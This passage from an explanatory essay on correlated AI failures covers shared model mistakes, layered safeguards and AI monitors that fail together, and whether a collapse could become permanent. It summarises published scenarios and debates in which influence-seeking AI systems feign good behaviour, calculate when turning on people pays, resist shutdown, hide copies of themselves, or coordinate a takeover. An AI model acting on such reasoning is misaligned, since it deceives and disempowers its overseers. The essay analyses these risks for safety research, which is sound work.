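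Eckhardt and Lee made the same point earlier about programmers. Suppose 20 questions in 100 are hard, and each of two models gets a random half of the hard ones wrong and everything else right. Both will be wrong on about five questions, as anyone who knew which questions were hard would expect. Someone who knew only that each model is 90 per cent accurate would expect one shared mistake and would see the other four as an excess.

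Jo and colleagues then found a problem with their own correction, which has to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the calculation attributed all their shared mistakes to hard questions. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. The method therefore could not reveal a blind spot shared by every available model. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

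A firm that wants a backup should care about the five joint failures regardless of the baseline, because a wrong payment does the same harm whether the two models share a quirk or the invoice is hard for all models. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the two models share a quirk, the firm can look for a third model without it, but if the invoice is hard for every model, the firm needs a person or a different kind of check.

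### Unfair decisions and simultaneous failures

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. If the firms' choices had been independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that such results matter less than they seem to, because the main concern is who gets a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, and all rankings are equally likely. Each applicant misses out in two of the six possible rankings if the firms share one, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs if they rank separately,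 so the chance is one in three either way.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms bring more information to a decision and are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of applicant a try. But a single algorithm that combines many different ones could give everyone much of that benefit, if building it is practical.

Their argument is convincing for jobs, but it depends on jobs being scarce. When a shared algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job. The number of simultaneous faults has no such limit. If a hundred firms' payment agents all misread a new invoice format, no other invoices get paid correctly to make up for it. A combined algorithm would outvote a mistake that only one of its parts makes, but if everyone used it, a bad update to the program that counts the votes would still affect them all.

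The hiring model and outcome homogenization are therefore mostly about the quality and fairness of decisions. The measurements of shared wrong answers and shared weaknesses to attack are more relevant to simultaneous failure, but they show only that models fail on the same input. The models fail simultaneously only if that input reaches many firms at about the same time, as it might after a tax authority changes a form.

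### Safeguards that fail together

Many safety plans for AI rely on layers of protection, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives an example of why the layers must fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they fail one time in ten, so all ten protect no better than one.

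As with backup machines, even a small shared cause removes most of the benefit of having several safeguards. If only 10 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, they all fail together about one time in 100.

Dung and Mai then checked which of seven general problems could make each of seven AI safety methods fail. The problems include sudden jumps in ability, models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and collusion between models.

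| Method | What it does | Problems that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People score a model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model scores the answers | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
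| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker models | 2 |

The first three methods, which are the easiest to add to current training, share almost all of their weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than using three methods with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. The main problem that could defeat both is a model that behaves well in training but generalises dangerously. That problem could also defeat every other method in the table except Scientist AI.

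These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. The counts also weight every problem equally, however serious it is. Some of the judgements are debatable. For iterated amplification, Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion in their table but describe both as possible in their text.

In the more ordinary case, one AI checks another. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 actions, and the checking model misses 10 per cent of harmful actions in general. If the two fail independently, one action in 10,000 is harmful and gets past the checker. But if they share blind spots and the checker misses 60 per cent of this agent's harmful actions, six in 10,000 get past. The checker is still worth having, because it catches the other 40 per cent. But a test on a varied collection of harmful actions would show a 10 per cent miss rate in both cases.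 Finding the real rate requires testing the checker on this agent's own mistakes, with people deciding which actions were harmful.

### What training can and can't fix

Developers could try to make models less likely to share mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far this is possible when several models have to learn from a single dataset. Its results are mathematical and concern simple yes-or-no decisions, so they are only a rough guide to large language models.

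They distinguish two reasons why all the models might fail on the same case. In the first, the data contain enough information to get the case right, but training is partly random and can produce a model that gets it wrong. If each model is trained again with new random choices, then under certain conditions the probability that they all fail shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

In the second, the data don't contain the case at all. If a kind of borrower makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a random set of n records contains none of them is

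(1 − p)ⁿ

If a group makes up one in 1,000 borrowers, a random set of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including no one from that group. Every model trained on those records may then reject the same reliable borrowers, and retraining on the same records can't help because they contain no examples from the group. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case there is no substitute for more data.

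A developer can also train each model on a different part of its data, which makes the models fail more independently but gives each less to learn from. In one standard setting, Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves of the data fail together less often, on average, than a single model trained on all of it fails. But splitting doesn't help with cases that are missing from all the data, and developers who gather data from the same public sources may all be missing the same cases. If so, a second model from another company gives no protection against them. Even a crude rule that stops any payment above a fixed amount might, because it doesn't depend on what either model has learned.

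## Whether such a failure could become permanent

CrowdStrike's customers repaired their computers within days, Railway restored PocketOS's database, and Baidu's robotaxis were reportedly back in parts of Wuhan after about four months. Some automation failures did permanent harm, such as the deaths on Air France 447, but people then repaired or replaced the machines involved. Several researchers argue that after a larger failure, people might never recover the ability to direct the systems that feed, govern and defend them.

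### Christiano's two routes to failure

Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways this could happen if researchers don't solve *intent alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their creators want. In both, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems because the systems are useful.

In the first part of the essay, people lose influence slowly because AI is better at goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make society better is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. For example, he expects companies to pursue value to customers as measured by profit, and eventually to do this mostly by manipulating customers and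 capturing regulators.

For a while, people can notice such problems and improve the measurements, as OpenAI did when users' approval ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter them. Later, correcting the measurements becomes too complicated for people, and AI systems that also pursue something easy to measure take over the task. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a time. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

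The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence could gain it by scoring well, since developers deploy the systems that do. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such systems, because it also favours those that are best at appearing well behaved. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

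At first these systems gain influence by being useful. Sometimes one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one that frightens them into reducing their dependence on the systems. Eventually people would be unable to recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together.

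The systems' incentives change at that point. While people can recover, they will shut down or replace a system that turns against them, so it does better to behave. To put this in simplified form, suppose a system controls resources worth C by behaving, would control G after a lasting collapse, and would lose everything if people recovered. If the chance of recovery is r, turning against people pays when

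(1 − r) × G > C

If G is 5 and C is 1, that happens once r falls below 80 per cent. The system itself needn't change. It may behave well for years and then stop because people have become more dependent on machines.

Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, the disturbance puts others in situations unlike their training, and more of them fail. Frightened people make further mistakes. This might look like an ordinary disaster at first, but afterwards people would face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't remove. In Christiano's account, an accident can start the collapse, but it becomes permanent because the systems seek influence.

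Christiano was describing what failure would look like, not predicting it. In the discussion beneath the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Would powerful systems want a collapse?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have a reason to police each other and make catastrophes less likely. In the example above, if a system already controls 4 of the 5 units it could control, turning against people is worthwhile only when the chance of recovery is below 20 per cent.

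Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader staging a coup at the same time. The world might already be unable to recover from that, but this doesn't make it likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate and hold each other to a plan. Christiano's argument has a gap here, because showing that people couldn't recover from a simultaneous failure does not show that one will occur.

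The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that such a failure may not need much coordination. In China's warlord era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders seized power without a binding agreement to act together. Dai thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they don't see how a coup would get them anything better than the power they already have. An AI system might have more reason to attempt one if it expected people to take back its influence, or if it could seize resources during the disorder.

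Dai's example counters the claim that strong coordination is necessary, but it is weak evidence about permanence, since China later had a central government again. Ngo then narrowed the question to whether the systems that would gain from a catastrophe could coordinate against those that opposed it. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. When Dai asked whether AI systems would cross that threshold sooner or later, Ngo answered "probably" but remained quite uncertain, and they did not settle how likely the scenario is.

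Ngo's objection has much less force against a shared fault, because ten thousand copies of a program can fail on the same date without coordinating, however much they have to lose. But the failed copies have no reason to keep people from repairing them. An accident easily explains why many systems would fail together, while Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems explains why people might be unable to recover.

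The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem. Readers, including a journalist at Vox, had taken the essay to describe a future without robot armies. Shulman thought that to displace people permanently, AI systems would have to control military force that even a united humanity couldn't defeat. Christiano replied that failure would come before that stage, because humanity isn't united and there are easier ways to lose than in a straightforward war. But he agreed that a takeover by force would follow, perhaps about a year later.

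On this account, a loss of control over AI could become permanent only if people also lost control of the police and the army. Until then, they could cut the power to a data centre or occupy a factory, even if this damaged the economy. Shulman also doubted that a partial loss of control would last. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to correct the other systems, while people who could no longer reverse the loss would go on to lose nearly everything.

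A later commenter lowered their confidence in the scenario because it was so vague. The essay doesn't make clear whether AI systems would have to control armies or basic infrastructure for a failure to be irrecoverable, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

### A mistaken order and a computerised food supply

In some accounts, AI systems cause a catastrophe without wanting anything. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) lists several dozen ways AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. One entry under human error is a wrong command to a robotic army, which then attacks people.

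They give this scenario only a few words and don't explain why a second command couldn't stop the attack. Perhaps the commanders would lose contact with the machines, the machines would reject the correction, or the attack would finish before anyone could send it. The last is the most plausible, because nuclear weapons already allow so little time. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer errors have been among the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that quick action by people prevented war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. If an automatic system had responded to that warning by launching missiles, switching it off afterward couldn't have undone the result.

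Civilian infrastructure such as power stations, transport and food production once worked without computers, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to become completely dependent on them. Switching the computers off would then leave people without food, heating and medicine. Some sites, including nuclear plants, stores of spent nuclear fuel and dams, become dangerous if nobody maintains them, so they can't simply stop operating.

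But their most severe infrastructure scenario is a deliberate attack rather than an accident. They judge that a computer virus with some AI abilities would not cause extinction if it affected only one area, such as home robots or factories. A global catastrophe becomes possible if one virus, or many at once, reaches almost all computers and is designed to do as much damage as possible. They also suggest that people could turn off the most vulnerable systems to avoid the worst. This defence weakens as dependence grows, because turning off the systems would itself cut off food and heating.

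### Production that nobody can halt

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a failure in which no single AI system or person is to blame. In the story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that keep human managers are slower and lose business. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

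The web of companies makes goods so cheaply that it is hard to prove in court that it harms consumers. The companies' own directors can't tell whether it still serves people. By the time everyone agrees that it doesn't, its facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up or ruined the farmland, water and air that people need.

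Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, companies automate managers first, and in another, engineers. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and strict countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens demand a shutdown, but their governments could impose one only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

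All three versions end the same way because competition keeps pushing companies towards faster production, no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if someone shut down one automated company, its competitors would take over its customers.

*TASRA* (2023), Critch's later paper with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, cites the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real failure of this general kind. Trading programs from many companies reacted to each other and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. The paper also compares dependence on AI to the dependence of some ant species on the acacia trees they live on. These ants have lost the ability to digest anything but food from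 the tree, so they have to protect it.

The production web scenario could happen without an AI system that plots to take power, but it requires more than an ordinary software fault. The companies' systems must pursue production in a way that departs from what people want, and robots must be able to mine, build and repair without human workers. Today's automated companies would soon stop if they lost their human suppliers and technicians. Even in the 2023 version, the best outcome is that people regain control through a coordinated shutdown, followed by decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

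### When nothing crashes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden failure. Governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't work without people. Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms make, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

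If AI does most of this work, the institutions lose a reason to look after people. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government with an automated police force and army would also no longer depend on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Many governments have treated people terribly, but they still needed some people's cooperation, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The core of the argument for permanence is Kulveit and colleagues' fear that an economy and a state run by AI would not have these limits. Such a system could keep working well by its own standards while people lost their money, their rights and finally their means of survival.

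They also doubt that one institution could rescue the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone whose job has disappeared. The payments let people buy food, but they also give the government more power over its citizens, who now depend on it for income while it no longer depends on their taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that slows the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes reject a technology. Jedlička quotes the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people may decide not to walk through. On this view, AI's future could branch or reverse in ways that the gradual accounts don't consider.

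China's reported pause in new permits for autonomous vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage supports Jedlička's argument, though it lasted only a few months. Jedlička somewhat overstates how little Kulveit and colleagues say about resistance. They argue that competitors would replace those who resist and that automated surveillance would make protest harder.

Resistance can also make a failure worse. One of Jedlička's own examples is a bank run, in which customers' fear that the bank will fail causes it to fail. Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly to suggest possibilities, and they can't show that people would resist AI early enough or in a useful way.

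Gradual disempowerment and a shared fault would still make each other more dangerous. A country that has stopped training people to do essential work will find it harder to recover from a crash. If its people have also lost political influence, they may be unable to make anyone pay for spare equipment or practice before the crash.

### The case that people would recover

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of advanced AI by fairly ordinary means. They agree that a person who has to approve every action tends to start approving them without checking. But engineers have many other tools, such as making systems stop when a limit is exceeded, giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it for unusual behaviour and making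 its actions reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organisations won't give an AI system important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly, its owners would stop using it long before anyone let it run a factory. Companies have a financial reason to avoid badly controlled AI, and regulators can strengthen that reason where market pressure is too weak.

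"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and more research could show whether it is. It compares this to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but only because they hadn't yet measured its path precisely.

This is a strong reply to stories in which people hand the world over to a machine that obviously misunderstands them, but it is weaker against latent faults. The software that destroyed Ariane 5 had worked well on Ariane 4, and CrowdStrike's mismatched fields did no harm for 142 days. Good performance in less important work shows only that the trigger hasn't occurred there. Some of the recommended safeguards would also have helped only if someone had installed them in the right place, as Knight Capital's unconnected trading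 limit showed.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two exceptions that matter for accidents. First, they accept that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, and that a sufficiently powerful company "might take down civilization with it". They see such concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents and recommend decentralisation. Second, they leave out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis, so their argument doesn't cover the robotic army, where a mistake might be hardest to undo.

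In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, from 2026, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. These objections matter most for systems that work against people. A slow start wouldn't prevent an accident, since many of the decisions behind unplanned automation are small and gradual.

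In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan defended their view that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of tightly restricting AI companies. They are mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, but a hospital that can keep running during a cyberattack can probably keep running after a faulty update too. They also admit that hospitals, schools and power grids are under-defended, and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. Their optimism about recovery therefore depends partly on work that governments have yet to do.

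The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, takes a position between the two camps. It found that AI systems had become better at working autonomously but still wrote faulty code and gave misleading advice, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site heise. Autonomous systems also make it harder for people to step in and limit the damage. Much of the experts' disagreement is about future systems. A system that makes frequent mistakes would be bad at resisting its operators, but those mistakes could still cause an accident.

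### What would have to be true

These arguments suggest four conditions under which people might not recover from a shared fault. Real failures have met parts of each one.

| Condition | Closest recorded case | Why it didn't last | Could an accident alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault reaches enough essential systems | CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers | Over 99 per cent of Windows machines kept working | Yes, if most essential services share a program or supplier |
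| Nobody can do the work by hand | PocketOS's customers lost their bookings | People still knew how to reconstruct them | Yes, over several years |
| Repair depends on the failed systems | Most Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings | Cloudflare's engineers could still replace the bad file | Yes, if nobody checks for circular dependence |
| The systems keep acting or resist repair | Knight Capital's router kept sending orders | Staff stopped it after 45 minutes | Partly |

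Within a single industry, recorded failures come closest to meeting the condition of *reach*. But a country needs food, water, power, medicine, transport and payments, and different programs run them. A fault in one of these can be severe while the others help with the recovery. A fault is much more dangerous if the same AI model does important work in all of them, or if they all rely on one cloud company. Even then, it would have to disable the services as well as the model. For example, a water company whose AI agent only writes its reports could lose the agent and still supply water.

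The loss of *manual work* matters because supplies run out while people make repairs. A rough estimate of the repair time is

days to repair = (failed machines × hours per repair) ÷ (repairers × hours each works per day)

Suppose a fault disables 20,000 machines that a region needs to distribute food. Each takes one person five hours to repair, and 100 people know how. Working ten hours a day, they would need 100 days, but the region has food for 30. If they also teach others, so that the number of repairers doubles every week, they finish on the 28th day. In reality, teaching would slow them down at first, though they would also start with the most important machines. The result depends heavily on how many people still understand the work well enough to teach it.

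Help from elsewhere would also give the region more time. After the CrowdStrike crash, thousands of IT departments worked on repairs at the same time and could use computers that hadn't crashed. But a region would have no such help if its neighbours had the same fault.

*Circular dependence* can arise unnoticed because each organisation usually plans for its own failure. Suppose engineers need the telephone network to coordinate the restart of a country's power stations, and the telephone exchanges have batteries that last eight hours. If the restart takes longer than that, the telephones fail and the engineers have to find another way to talk to each other. This could happen even if both companies had passed tests of their own backup equipment.

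AI could create a similar circular dependency in software. A firm may use AI agents to find and repair faults in its other agents, but if they all run the same model, the repair agents may have the same fault. Going back to an earlier model might not help, because an error in training can affect several generations. The developer would then need people who can work on the system without the agents. Recovery would be slow, but it would be impossible only if nobody could do this work or if something essential ran out first.

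Resistance is the hardest condition for an accident to meet. A faulty machine can keep acting, and it can unintentionally frustrate a repair, as Boeing's MCAS did on the second 737 MAX that crashed. A fault that spreads between agents could come back after every repair. If technicians clean 100 agents a day and the remaining faulty ones reinfect 120, the number of faulty agents will grow by 20 a day. The technicians could still stop the outbreak by switching off every agent at once, if people can manage without them for long enough.

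Most faulty systems also run out of a resource they need, as when a trading program runs out of money or a weapon runs out of ammunition. They could keep going indefinitely only if other systems resupplied them and people couldn't cut off the supply. An ordinary fault doesn't make a machine hide copies of itself or disable its off switch, but an influence-seeking system might do either, because it would have a reason to resist being shut down. Such a system would also be an accident in the sense that nobody in Christiano's essay sets out to build one.

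The conditions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk. For example, a firm that stops doing a job by hand is also likely to lose the people who could repair the automated system without relying on it. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

There are two ways an accident could have a permanent result without meeting the last condition. It could do its damage before anyone can respond, as a mistaken nuclear launch would, or it could interrupt essential supplies for longer than people can survive. Either could kill enormous numbers of people, but survivors might still be able to rebuild, and the faulty machines would not be working against them. The damage would be permanent for humanity as a whole only if it left too few people to rebuild, or too little for them to live on.

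People might also choose to keep a harmful system running. Suppose an automated network supplies most of a country's food but slowly poisons its farmland. Switching it off would cause a famine this year, while leaving it on does a little more damage each year. The damage could continue even if the machines never resisted a shutdown, because each government would have a good reason to leave the decision to the next one. The country can shut the network down without a famine only if it first builds another food supply, and each year of delay leaves less good land for that.
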